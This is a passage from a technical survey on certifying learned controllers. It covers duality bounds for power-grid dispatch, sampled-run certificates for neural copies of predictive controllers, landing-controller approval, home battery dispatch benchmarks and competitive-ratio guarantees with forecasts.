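A distribution shift therefore makes the hybrid slower, not less accurate. If a storm produces demand patterns unlike any in training, most problems may go to the solver, and a batch that normally takes less than a second on the largest grid would take 12 minutes. Operators who rely on the faster time need a plan for this delay, because they most need quick answers in unusual conditions.

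*Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) takes a different approach to loose bounds, using conformal prediction to estimate from errors on past cases how far a new prediction is likely to be from the truth. This can give a smaller gap than duality alone, but the bound is again statistical, so an operator who uses it gives up the protection against distribution shift.

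### When a small gap is not enough

The bound on the gap is only meaningful for a plan that the grid can carry out. In the two-plant example, 80 MW from A and 18 MW from B would cost $2,500, equal to the bound. The calculated gap is zero, but the plan leaves 2 MW of demand unmet. Klamkin and colleagues prevent this error by correcting every plan to meet demand, but they allow overloaded lines at a penalty of 150,000 per unit of overload. On a grid with costs of 6 million an hour (an invented figure), a 1% tolerance is 60,000, so a plan with an overload of 0.4 units could pass. The program already calculates the overloads, so an operator can check them separately with almost no extra computation.

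The data also have to be correct. If a fault has reduced plant A's capacity to 60 MW and the operator's model still has 80, the program will check the 70 MW plan against the wrong limit. The DC approximation can also hide problems, since a plan within 1% of the DC optimum may overload a line or cause a voltage problem on the real AC grid.

Duality can provide bounds for the AC problem too, but only through a relaxation, which is an easier problem that allows every real plan and some impossible ones. For a line between buses i and j, let w_i and w_j be the squared voltages at the two ends, and let c and s be the product of the two voltages times the cosine and the sine of the angle between them. On a real grid,

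w_i w_j = c² + s²

Averaging two states that satisfy this equation usually gives a state that does not, which is why the problem is non-convex. A common relaxation replaces the equals sign with ≥, and the averages become acceptable. Since the relaxed problem allows more plans, its optimum cannot be higher than the real one:

dual bound ≤ relaxed optimum ≤ AC optimum ≤ cost of any feasible AC plan

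In *Activate the Dual Cones*, Rafiei and Chevalier (2026) derived a function that gives a guaranteed lower bound on AC cost in this way. On grids of up to 1,354 buses, their method reached the same values as a specialised solver. They did not train a network, but a network could supply the function's inputs. *Optimization Learning* (2025) recommends this general approach of relaxing the problem first, then taking the dual of the relaxed problem and training a network on that dual.

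The certified gap includes the difference between the relaxed and the AC optimum. If the AC optimum is $100 and the relaxed one is $97, even a perfect plan with a perfect dual bound has a certified gap of 3.1%, so at a tolerance of 1% the hybrid would reject every plan. Tighter relaxations reduce this difference but take longer to solve. *Tight-and-Cheap Conic Relaxation for the AC Optimal Power Flow Problem* (Bingane, Anjos and Le Digabel, 2019) reports that the semidefinite relaxation, the tightest of the common ones, is exact for many grids. The paper's own relaxation is nearly as tight, and on grids of up to 6,515 buses it took as little as a tenth of the time to solve as a semidefinite version designed for large grids. But no relaxation makes the plan feasible. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck note that satisfying non-convex constraints is NP-hard in general, so a quick correction like the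 one for DC plans cannot guarantee a valid AC plan.

The certificate covers only the costs in the problem the operator entered, and the hybrid's tests treated each hour separately. Suppose demand in the two-plant example will rise from 100 to 130 MW in the next hour, and plant B can increase its output by at most 20 MW an hour. If the operator chooses the optimum for the first hour, B runs at 20 MW and can reach only 40 MW in the second, leaving the grid 10 MW short. The network's plan of 70 and 30 MW, with its certified gap of 16%, is the cheapest one that avoids the shortage. An operator could calculate a bound for both hours together in one linear programme, but that bound would depend on the forecast of 130 MW. A guarantee that doesn't depend on a forecast requires a different method, such as the competitive ratios used for home batteries.

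## Learned copies of predictive controllers: certificates from sampled runs

The grid certificates treat each hour separately, whereas model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead. At each step, it measures the state and searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective over a short future window while keeping the system within its limits. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the new state.

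This planning can take too long. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed an MPC that adjusts the coolant flow in a simulated chemical reactor to hold the reaction near an unstable operating point. The controller has to act every 0.1 seconds, but each plan took 0.71 seconds to compute on average. They therefore solved the planning problem in advance for 1.6 million states and trained a neural network to reproduce the first action of each solution. The network computes an action in 3 milliseconds.

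### How small errors grow

As with the aircraft networks, a copy's small errors can add up in a closed loop. They can also lead the copy into states the teacher never reached, and training data from the teacher's own runs may contain nothing similar to those states.

Suppose the teacher's corrections shrink any deviation to a fraction ρ of its size at each step, and the copy adds an error of at most e. The deviation d then follows

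d_{t+1} ≤ ρ d_t + e

and can grow to at most e / (1 − ρ). With e = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.02. With ρ = 0.99 it is 1, a hundred times the error of a single step. Even this limit assumes that the error stays at 0.01. If a deviation of 1 takes the system outside the training data, the error may increase, and the deviation will increase with it.

A low training loss cannot rule this out. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on their network's loss on new runs of the teacher, but point out that it implies neither stability nor near-optimal cost once the network is in control. Their loss also grows only logarithmically for large errors, so an error ten times as large may only double the loss while multiplying a quadratic cost by 100.

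One remedy is to collect training data across the whole state space, as Hertneck and colleagues did with a fine grid over the reactor's two state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this soon becomes impractical. For a quadcopter with ten variables, 9.6 million samples amount to only about five grid points per variable. Another remedy is to train the network on states that its own actions produce. Wu and Scaglione do this for robot navigation and power grids in *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026), and prove that errors don't accumulate as long as conditions stay within the range they modelled.

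### A teacher that tolerates mistakes

Hertneck and colleagues instead changed the teacher so that a copy could make small errors without causing harm. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Choose the largest error in the action that the teacher must tolerate. For the reactor this was 0.0051, on a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2.
2. Make the teacher plan within tighter limits than the real ones, so that errors of this size cannot push the system over the real limits. The margin grows along the plan because the effects of errors add up, as in the recursion for d. With the published constants, the limits shrink by about 27% by the end of the reactor's 180-step plan.
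3. Train the network to copy this cautious teacher.
4. Simulate the network from random starting states and solve the teacher's problem at every state it visits. A run passes if the two actions never differ by more than the tolerated error before the system gets close to its target, where a simple linear controller can take over.

A theorem then guarantees that every run that passes is stable and stays within the limits. A run that fails the test may still be safe, so the pass rate can underestimate the share of safe runs. The scheme depends on a teacher whose tolerated error is large enough for a network to achieve. With an older way of tightening the limits, the tolerated error for the reactor would have been at most 10⁻⁴¹, which is far too small.

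Of 34,980 simulated runs, 99.87% passed. The researchers concluded with 99% confidence that the network is stable and respects the limits from at least 99% of starting states. The procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer.

### How many runs are enough

The simplest certificate comes from a test without failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the probability of 459 clean runs is just under 1%. An engineer who sees 459 clean runs can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim requires 662 runs.

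Hoeffding's inequality requires many more. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is no more than ε above the measured one, it needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the one-sided inequality requires about 23,000 runs. Hertneck and colleagues used the two-sided version, which requires about 26,500. The inequality holds for any measured rate, including 50%, where chance variation is largest, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, while halving the failure rate to be ruled out in a zero-failure test only doubles it.

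The reactor results show how much this weakens the guarantee. Hoeffding's margin for 34,980 runs is 0.87 points, which lowers the measured pass rate of 99.87% to 99.0%, so the failure rate could be as high as 1%. An exact binomial calculation from the roughly 45 failed runs puts the true failure rate below 0.2% with the same confidence, a bound about five times tighter.

Both calculations assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs and repeats the test until it passes, which gives a poor controller extra chances to pass by luck. This hardly matters here, because a network that failed 1% of the time would have produced about 350 failures instead of 45. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting the number of attempts and dividing the permitted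 error probability among them. With ten attempts at an overall confidence of 99%, each zero-failure test for a 1% failure rate needs only 688 runs, compared with 459 for a single attempt.

A failure rate of 1% per run may also be far too high. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Aviation authorities often set targets closer to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that rate with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such reliability for life-critical software. A thousand computers simulating at 100 times real speed would still take about five years, and the result would hold only for the simulation.

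### Cost certificates for 28 linear systems

Hertneck and colleagues' certificate covers stability and limits but does not bound the extra cost. Bin Mohaya and colleagues certify the cost for a single transformer that controls many different machines. The transformer learns to imitate the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost and no limits on states or actions. This problem is much easier than constrained MPC because a formula gives the optimal action and cost from any state.

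The formula also gives the exact price of each error. If the network's action differs from the optimal one by e_t at step t, the extra cost over the optimum is

Σ e_t² W

where W is a constant that depends on the system and the cost (a matrix if there are several actions). The sum assumes that the optimal controller takes over at the end of the run. In the simplest case, the state changes by exactly the amount of the action, and each step costs the state squared plus the action squared. W is then 2.62, and the optimal cost from a state of 1 is 1.62. A single error of 0.1 adds 0.026, or 1.6%. Ten such errors add 16%, whenever they occur.

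For each of 28 simulated systems, the researchers ran the network 200 times and recorded the largest extra cost. They then ran it another 1,000 times, for 500 steps each, and counted how often the extra cost exceeded that maximum. Every run had a new starting state, one of nine cost settings, and physical parameters up to 10% above or below their usual values. The network had trained on 15 of the systems, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy for each of the other 13.

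With 95% confidence for each system, the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most about 3%. The threshold is below 1% extra cost for nine systems and below 10% for twenty. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| System | In training | Median extra cost (%) | Threshold (%) | Largest in 1,000 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| DC motor | Yes | 0.004 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
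| Flexible joint | Yes | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| Fluid tank | No | 0.23 | 9.6 | 130 |
| Segway | No | 13 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Inverted pendulum | No | 4.4 | 1,100 | 6,200 |

The 3% figure is weak evidence of the network's quality. If the threshold is the largest of 200 random results, a new result will exceed it about once in 201 runs on average, however bad the controller is. The thresholds themselves distinguish a good controller from a bad one. They exceed 10% for two of the 15 systems in the training set and for six of the 13 others, even after fine-tuning.

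The certificate limits how often the extra cost exceeds the threshold, but not by how much. On the fluid tank, 1% of runs exceeded the 9.6% threshold, and the worst run had more than twice the optimal cost. On the inverted pendulum, the median cost was close to the optimum, but the worst run had 63 times the optimal cost.

The certificate doesn't cover the network's behaviour after step 500. To extend the guarantee to the whole future, the researchers switch to the LQR at that point, which requires a model of the system. The network doesn't otherwise need a model, and an engineer who has one could use the LQR from the start. On 24 of the systems, the switch would affect little of the cost, because the median cost remaining at step 500 was under 1% of the total, though more remained on the four slowest systems.

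### Approving a landing controller

A test can count safe runs even when nobody can compute the optimal cost. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train controllers to land a simplified two-dimensional aircraft. A landing counts as safe only if the position, both speeds and the pitch angle are within limits at touchdown and both legs touch the ground.

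They require a controller to land safely at least 95% of the time. Before testing, they treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update these probabilities after each landing. After n safe landings without a failure, the probability that the true rate is at least 95% is

1 − 0.95^(n+1)

Ten safe landings out of ten give a probability of only 43%. After at least 30 landings, the rule approves a controller if this probability reaches 95% and rejects it if the probability falls to 5%. If it has done neither after 100 landings, the decision remains open. The table shows six of the twelve controllers, trained with the PPO and SAC algorithms.

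| Controller | Training steps (millions) | Safe landings (%) | Probability of meeting the 95% requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 89.8 | 0.012 | Reject |
| PPO | 7 | 94.1 | 0.24 | Open |
| PPO | 8 | 87.2 | 0.0005 | Reject |
| PPO | 10 | 95.7 | 0.57 | Open |
| SAC | 1 | 88.0 | 0.002 | Reject |
| SAC | 2 | 99.0 | 0.96 | Approve |

The PPO controllers' reward generally rose during training, but their share of safe landings fell from 94.1% after 7 million steps to 87.2% after 8 million, and the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 0.24 to almost zero. Each share is based on about 100 landings, so some of the drop may be chance. Some landings with high rewards also broke touchdown limits. The reward adds up performance over the whole flight, so a smooth approach can partly make up for a bad touchdown in the reward, but not in the safety test.

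A simpler rule that approves any controller with a measured success rate above 95% would have accepted the PPO controller trained for 10 million steps. Jiang and Yang's rule is stricter, but it checks the results after every landing. By direct calculation, a controller that lands safely exactly 95% of the time would pass about 8% of tests. One with a true rate of 98%, which comfortably meets the requirement, would pass only about half, because the rule allows at most one failure within 100 landings.

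Jiang and Yang state that the SAC controller won approval after 74 landings, but that number doesn't fit their rule. With one failure in 100 landings, the controller would have met the rule after either 58 or 92, depending on when the failure occurred. The approval is still correct under the rule, since 99 safe landings out of 100 give the published probability of 0.96.

### If deployment differs from the tests

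All of these certificates assume that conditions in deployment come from the same distribution as the test runs. For the reactor, that means starting states spread evenly over the feasible region, and for the 28 linear systems, parameters within 10% of their usual values. Jiang and Yang warn that their approval may not hold under a different distribution of disturbances. A controller that fails in 1% of test conditions will fail every time at a new site that has only those conditions.

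A certificate can survive a shift if someone limits the size of the shift. Suppose no set of conditions is more than L times as likely in deployment as in testing. The conditions that cause failure are one such set, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ L × failure rate in testing

For example, if gusty landings made up 2% of the tests but make up 10% of real landings, and no other condition has become more than five times as common, then L = 5. A certified failure rate of 1% in the tests becomes 5% in deployment. Adding a total variation distance of 8 points instead, as for the truck, would give 9%. To certify a failure rate of 1% in deployment, the certified rate in the tests must be 0.2%, which takes 2,301 runs without a failure instead of 459.

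If engineers know how much more or less common each condition has become, they can weight the test results by that change to estimate the new failure rate. This takes more runs, because a few results with large weights can dominate the estimate. With weights of up to 5, Hoeffding's inequality needs 25 times as many runs for the same margin. If the engineers know only a limit on the shift, they can calculate the worst failure rate over all distributions within that limit. This is called a distributionally robust bound, and the inequality with L is a simple example.

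None of this helps with conditions the tests never included. A machine 15% heavier than usual could not have appeared in the 28 systems' test runs, so no finite L covers it. A conformal alarm might detect the change during operation, but it could not restore the certificate.

Lefringhausen and colleagues make the test distribution less arbitrary by using measurements from the real system to infer which models and noise levels are plausible. They draw test cases from that range and simulate the controller on each one. However, they have to choose a family of models and assign initial probabilities within it, and their guarantee assumes the true system is a random draw from those initial probabilities. If a pump has a fault that none of the models can represent, the certificate may be wrong, however many test cases they draw.

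### Checking every plan before using it

Another approach does not depend on the distribution of test runs. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train a network to output the teacher's whole plan instead of just its first action. The controller can then check each plan before using it, much as the grid program checked each dispatch plan.

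The controller always keeps a reserve plan that it already knows to be safe. At every step it does the following:

1. Measure the state and let the network propose a new plan.
2. Simulate the plan with a model of the system. Check that it stays within all limits and ends in the terminal set, a region around the target where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. If the new plan passes, compare its predicted cost with that of the reserve plan and choose the cheaper one. If it fails, choose the reserve plan.
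4. Apply the first action of the chosen plan.
5. Remove that action from the plan and add one action of the simple controller at the end. The result is the new reserve plan.

The proof is by induction. If the chosen plan is safe now, the rest of it is still safe at the next step, and the added action keeps the system inside the terminal set. The controller therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, however badly the network performs. It must start with one safe plan, which is easy to find if the system starts at rest or in a known state.

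The predicted cost of the remaining plan also falls at each step by at least the cost just incurred, so the total cost of the run cannot exceed the predicted cost of the first safe plan. If engineers compute that first plan with the original MPC, the run will cost no more than the MPC predicted at the start.

The tests used a reactor and a quadcopter flying near a wall. Without the check, the network kept 99.9% of simulated reactor runs within the limits, but only 84.8% of quadcopter flights. With the check, every run of both systems stayed within the limits. In one flight, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, but without the check the quadcopter soon hit the wall. With the check, the controller used the reserve plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

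The quadcopter used the reserve plan 8% of the time, mostly because the network's plan would have broken a limit. The reactor used it 49% of the time, almost always because it scored better on the control objective. If a network often proposes bad plans, the controller keeps replaying old ones, which is safe but may score poorly on that objective. To prevent this, Hose and colleagues trained their networks to copy a cautious controller with tightened limits, as Hertneck and colleagues had done. Small copying errors then rarely make a plan fail the check.

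Checking a plan takes a single simulation. For the quadcopter, the network and the check together took 0.2 milliseconds, while solving the full planning problem took seconds, far too long for a controller that must act every 0.1 seconds. The solver was slower partly because it started from scratch each time.

The check does not measure how far a plan is from the optimum. According to Hose and colleagues, an earlier method for linear systems measures this distance by training a second network on the dual problem, as in the power-grid work, but needs a separate backup controller for plans that fail.

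Because the proof makes no assumption about how often each state occurs, it also covers states unlike any in the training data, as long as the controller has a safe plan to start from. It assumes that the model is exact and that the controller measures the state without error. Suppose a quadcopter is flying at 2 m/s towards a wall 0.52 metres away, and the model predicts that it can brake at 4 m/s². The plan to stop in 0.50 metres passes the check. If a worn motor reduces the braking to 3.6 m/s², the quadcopter needs 0.56 metres and hits the wall. The reserve plan relies on the same braking, so it fails too. Hose and colleagues leave such model errors to future work. Planning with a safety margin could prevent this crash, but it would require a bound on the model's error.

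## Home batteries and guarantees that hold for any price sequence

The plan checks for the reactor and the quadcopter rely on a model that predicts the result of each action. A home battery is easy to model, but its best action depends on future weather and electricity prices, which no model of the battery can predict.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Battery Dispatch Optimisation* (2024), by Schonenberg, Mathur and colleagues at Leiden University and Shell, compares learned controllers for a home battery with a planner with perfect foresight. The simulated house, in The Hague, has solar panels, a battery and one appliance, a heat pump. Each hour, the controller chooses one of five actions: do nothing, charge the battery from the grid, charge it from the panels, run the heat pump from the battery, or sell stored energy. Solar power can reach the heat pump only through the battery.

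The weather and prices came from records for 2017 to 2019. The researchers trained the controllers on the first 26 months and alternated the last ten between validation and testing so that both sets covered all seasons. Their benchmark used mixed-integer linear programming, which minimises a linear cost when some of the choices are yes or no. Every six hours, it made a new plan using the true prices, sunshine and heating demand for the next 12 hours.

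| Controller | Monthly cost (€) | Share of the planner's saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery never used | 89.07 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 83.13 | 65 |
| PPO | 82.99 | 66 |
| Deep Q-network | 82.35 | 73 |
| MDQL | 80.78 | 90 |
| Planner with foresight | 79.87 | 100 |

MDQL, the researchers' own method, trains four estimates of each action's future reward and penalizes actions on which they disagree. Its bill is 1.1% above the planner's. The share of the planner's saving that MDQL achieves is a better measure, because even a house that never uses its battery has a bill within 12% of the planner's.

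### An optimum that looked 12 hours ahead

The planner planned at most 12 hours ahead because solving for several months at once would have taken too long. Its result is therefore not the true hindsight optimum, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Multi Dynamics- and Q-Learning with Shared State Representations for Battery Dispatch Optimisation*, the thesis behind the benchmark, Schonenberg (2023) let MDQL plan eight hours ahead with the true future values and use its learned estimates for everything after that. MDQL scored −393.79 in total over the five test months, beating the planner's supposed upper bound of −400.69.

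The score is roughly the electricity bill in euros with a minus sign, plus some small penalties. Never using the battery scores −445.34, and MDQL without foresight scores −405.76. That improvement is 89% of what the 12-hour planner achieves but only 77% of what the better planner achieves, and the true optimum may be higher still.

The better planner had less information about the future, so its advantage probably comes from how it values the energy left in the battery at the end of its window. Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series in Battery Energy Management*, found a similar weakness in a planner with perfect but limited foresight. It had to discharge the battery before its window ended, and at some industrial sites it achieved as little as 68% of the saving available with perfect foresight of the whole year. A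 learned controller without foresight beat it at two of the five sites.

The Leiden savings also leave out most of the battery's wear. The researchers penalized the controller for wear only when it sold energy to the grid, which it then hardly ever did. When Schonenberg penalized wear on every discharge, the best policy was to leave the battery idle. He concluded that, with his rough estimate of wear, a home battery did not pay for itself in 2023.

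### New weather and new sites

Schonenberg was also concerned that extreme weather may become more frequent as the climate changes, though he did not expect a slow rise in average temperature to cause much trouble. A controller may have been trained on too little extreme weather, or none. It might then need retraining at intervals and separate training for each climate, whereas a planner would only need a different weather forecast.

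The benchmark does not test this, because the test months come from the same place as the training months and begin right after them. One of Schonenberg's experiments suggests that old data can lose their value. MDQL scored about one point better when he left out the first four of the 26 training months, and he suspected that the electricity market had changed since then. However, that difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

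Yin and colleagues trained a network to copy the decisions of a planner that knew the whole future, using a year of data from each of the five industrial sites. On the following year, the network achieved 62–77% of the largest possible saving, while predictive controllers with realistic forecasts reached at most 67%. To test the network on changed inputs, the researchers then replaced one input at a time with another site's demand, solar data from Helsinki or German electricity prices from 2021.

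The network trained at one site still achieved 62–75% of the possible saving under all nine of these changes. The network trained at another site ranged from 59% down to −8%, where a negative figure means the electricity bill was higher than it would have been without a battery. Changes in solar power reduced the saving most. Changes in price had very little effect, but this was a mild test because the researchers had rescaled the 2021 prices to the familiar range and then varied them by at most 30%. They recommend training at sites where the battery is used heavily, and they do not claim that their controllers generalise to arbitrary conditions.

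### A guarantee for one sale

The owner of the second site could not have predicted from either study that the battery would lose money. Competitive analysis, a branch of computer science, studies rules that guarantee a share of the hindsight optimum for any sequence of prices or other inputs.

Suppose a battery holds 1 kWh that its owner must sell by the end of the day. The price changes every hour, and the owner knows only that it will stay between 10 and 90 cents. The owner's rule is to sell at the first price of at least 30 cents, the square root of 10 × 90, or in the last hour if the price has not reached 30 cents by then.

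This rule always earns at least a third of the day's best price:

- If some price reaches 30 cents, the owner earns at least 30. The best price is at most 90, so 30 is at least a third of it.
- If no price reaches 30 cents, the best price was below 30. The owner sells in the last hour for at least 10, which is more than a third of it.

In the earlier four-price example, an owner following the rule would sell at 30 cents on both days. On day B, the owner would miss the later price of 90 cents, which is the worst case. On day A, the best price is only 40 cents.

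A different threshold would weaken the guarantee. Thresholds of 20 and 45, for example, each guarantee only about 22% of the best price. With a threshold of 20, the owner may sell at 20 just before the price rises to 90, and with a threshold of 45, the owner may refuse 44 and end up with 10.

No other rule of this kind can guarantee a larger share. Suppose the first price is 30. If the rule accepts it, the next price may be 90, and if the rule refuses it, every later price may be 10. In both cases the rule gets a third of the best price. With prices between L and U, the best threshold is √(LU) and the guaranteed share is √(L/U).

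Selling in parts can improve the guarantee. If the owner sells half the energy at the first price of at least 25.5 cents and the other half at the first price of at least 45.2, the guaranteed share rises to 39%. For example, if the best price is just under 45.2 cents, the owner earns at least 25.5 cents per kWh on one half and at least 10 on the other. The average is at least 17.75 cents, or 39% of the best price.

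### What the guarantee assumes

The proof does not depend on how likely any price is, so it needs no training data and holds under any distribution shift that keeps prices between the two bounds. If a price falls outside the bounds, the guarantee can fail. An owner who sells at 30 cents before the price reaches 900 earns a thirtieth of the best price. If the owner had expected prices of up to 900 cents, the threshold would have been 95 cents and the guaranteed share only about 11%.

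Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues note in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) that without known bounds on prices, every rule for this kind of trade can do arbitrarily badly. A legal price cap, such as the one in the Indian market discussed earlier, can supply the upper bound, but the guarantee will be weak if the cap is far above normal prices.

The lower bound on prices matters as much as the upper bound. Electricity prices in many markets fall below zero when wind and solar plants produce more than customers need, and the hand-written rules in the Leiden benchmark include a special case for this. An owner who refuses 25 cents and then has to sell at −5 loses money. If the owner can keep the energy instead, the income is zero, which is still 0% of the 25 cents refused.

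A battery that buys as well as sells has a more basic problem, because no rule can guarantee it a positive share of the optimal trading profit, even if prices stay between 10 and 90 cents. Suppose the battery starts empty and the first price is 20 cents. If the rule buys anything, the price may drop to 10 and stay there for the rest of the day, so the battery makes a loss while the optimum is to do nothing. If the rule buys nothing, the next and last price may be 90, so the optimum earns 70 cents and the rule earns zero.

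Researchers can avoid this by comparing total costs instead of profits. If a household must buy 1 kWh by the end of the day, it can buy at the first price of 30 cents or less, or in the last hour if no such price appears. By the same argument as for selling, it then never pays more than three times the lowest price, so this rule has a competitive ratio of 3 when measured in costs.

### Adding a forecast without trusting it completely

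These rules ignore forecasts, which are often good. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) shows how to use a learned forecast and still keep a guarantee. The problem it studies is usually described as a choice between renting and buying skis, but it also applies to energy.

Suppose a factory pays an extra 1 euro an hour for grid power during a shortage of unknown length. It can avoid the surcharge by switching to its own generator, which costs 10 euros to start and, for simplicity, nothing to run. With hindsight, the factory would start the generator at once if the shortage lasted more than 10 hours and would otherwise never start it. The optimal cost is therefore 1 euro per hour of shortage, up to a maximum of 10 euros.

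Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to start the generator at the beginning of hour 10. The factory then pays at most 9 + 10 = 19 euros, just under twice the optimum.

With a forecast of how long the shortage will last, the obvious rule is to start the generator immediately if the forecast is 10 hours or more and never to start it otherwise. This is optimal if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is under 10 hours and the shortage lasts 1,000, the factory pays 1,000 euros instead of 10.

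Kumar and colleagues use the forecast to adjust the starting time, but limit its influence by choosing a number λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The factory starts the generator at the beginning of hour 10λ if the forecast is long, and at the beginning of hour 10/λ if it is short. With λ = 0.5, these are hours 5 and 20. The table covers every possible case.

| Forecast | Actual length (hours) | Cost (€) | Optimal cost (€) | Worst ratio |
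|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| Long | 5–9 | 14 | 5–9 | 2.8 |
| Long | 10 or more | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Short | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1 |
| Short | 10–19 | 10–19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Short | 20 or more | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The factory pays at most 1.4 times the optimum if the forecast is right about whether the shortage will last at least 10 hours, and at most 2.9 times if it is wrong. For any starting cost, the proven limits are 1 + λ for a correct forecast and 1 + 1/λ for any forecast, or 1.5 and 3 here, where λ is 0.5. Researchers call the first limit consistency and the second robustness.

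Trusting the forecast more lowers the limit that applies when the forecast is right, but raises the limit that holds for any forecast. With λ = 0.2, the factory starts the generator in hour 2 or hour 50, depending on the forecast, and the limits are 1.2 and 6. With λ = 1, it starts the generator in hour 10 whatever the forecast, and both limits are 2. According to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), no rule without randomness can achieve a better trade-off.

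Choosing the starting hour at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers the limits on the average cost. For λ = 0.5 and a large starting cost, the limits fall to about 1.27 and 2.54. This only works if the length of the shortage doesn't depend on the hour the factory draws.

A forecast can help the battery's owner in a similar way. Suppose the owner accepts a guarantee of a quarter of the best price instead of a third. Any threshold between 22.5 and 40 cents provides that guarantee, so the owner can use a forecast of the day's best price to choose a threshold within this range. With a correct forecast of 35, the owner sets the threshold at 35 and sells at the day's best price. With a correct forecast of 80, the owner sets the threshold at 40 and earns at least half the best price. Whenever the forecast is correct, the owner is guaranteed at least 44% of the best price.

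### Charging by a deadline with a peak charge

Large customers often pay for their highest power demand as well as for energy. Bibbens and colleagues studied a buyer who needs a fixed amount of energy by a deadline, such as a company that must charge its electric vans before morning. With the amount set to 1, the buyer's cost is

Σ p_t x_t + C · max x_t

where p_t is the price in period t, x_t is the amount bought then and C is the peak charge. Buying everything at the lowest price saves on energy but creates the highest possible peak, and no later decision can undo it.

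The proposed rule depends on a price level Φ. In any plan, each unit bought below Φ saves the difference between Φ and its price. No period's purchase exceeds the plan's peak, so the total saving is at most the peak times the sum of those differences across periods. If that sum is at most C, the peak charge is at least as large as the saving, and no plan can cost less than Φ. This is a lower bound from duality, like the one for power-grid dispatch, but the buyer can calculate it from the prices seen so far.

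Suppose Φ is 40, C is 30 and the first two prices are 25 and 30. These prices are 15 and 10 below Φ, so the buyer buys half the energy (15/30) in the first period and a third (10/30) in the second. If enough low prices follow, the buyer finishes buying at prices below 40. If not, the differences add up to less than C, so even the offline optimum must cost at least 40. The algorithm also limits how much the buyer has to buy at once as the deadline approaches.

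With T periods, the resulting competitive ratio is

√( U / (L + C/T) )

up to a constant factor, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than another constant factor. For prices between 10 and 90, 24 periods and a peak charge of 240, the formula gives 2.1, compared with 3 when there is no peak charge. The lower ratio does not mean that the buyer wastes less money, because even the offline optimum now includes a peak charge of at least 10.

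Adding a forecast by mixing its plan half and half with the cautious plan can produce a high peak charge. If a bad forecast leads to a plan that buys everything in one period, the mixture still buys half of it then, while an even spread over 24 periods would buy only 1/24 in each. The peak charge is then 12 times as high as necessary, and this ratio grows with the number of periods. Bibbens and colleagues' algorithm instead follows the forecast only while the accumulated cost, including the peak charge, stays within a budget.

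They tested their algorithms on historical prices from four US grid regions, using day-ahead prices as the forecast. The versions that used the forecast came within about 20% of the offline optimum on average. They describe these test cases as predictable, so the result mainly shows that algorithms protected against bad forecasts can still perform well when forecasts are good. The evidence for the protection itself comes from the proof.

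Battery wear is harder to include because it depends on how the owner has used the battery before. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) proposes algorithms with similar guarantees for this problem, but leaves tests with realistic wear models and price data to future work.

### Are such guarantees too loose to be useful?

The French battery bidder described earlier earned 78% of the optimum knowing only average prices, so a guaranteed third of the best price looks poor by comparison. The guarantee is low because it has to cover price sequences that may never occur. Bibbens and colleagues themselves say that algorithms designed purely for the worst case can be too conservative in practice.

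They reply that a limit on the damage is worth having because prices are hard to predict and their patterns change, and that a forecast can recover most of the loss on ordinary days. A competitive ratio of 3 limits what the owner can pay but doesn't predict what the owner will usually pay. Engineers can therefore judge a controller's normal performance by its average result on real data and use the ratio only to limit its losses when the forecast fails.

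In the factory example, protection with λ = 0.5 costs 4 euros every time a long forecast is right, because the factory pays 14 euros instead of 10. If the forecast is short and the shortage lasts 100 hours, the factory pays 29 euros, whereas it would pay 100 if it trusted the forecast completely. The protection then saves 71 euros, enough to cover the extra 4 euros on 17 correct long forecasts. If such failures are much rarer than that, the protection costs more than it saves on average, and the factory should choose a smaller λ or accept the occasional loss.

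An engineer who sets λ from past failures again assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the forecasts become less reliable, the chosen λ may no longer give the lowest average cost, but the factory will still pay at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum. The proof of that limit covers shortages of any length, but it assumes that the generator starts when the rule requires it.

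## Backup controllers that take over from a learned one

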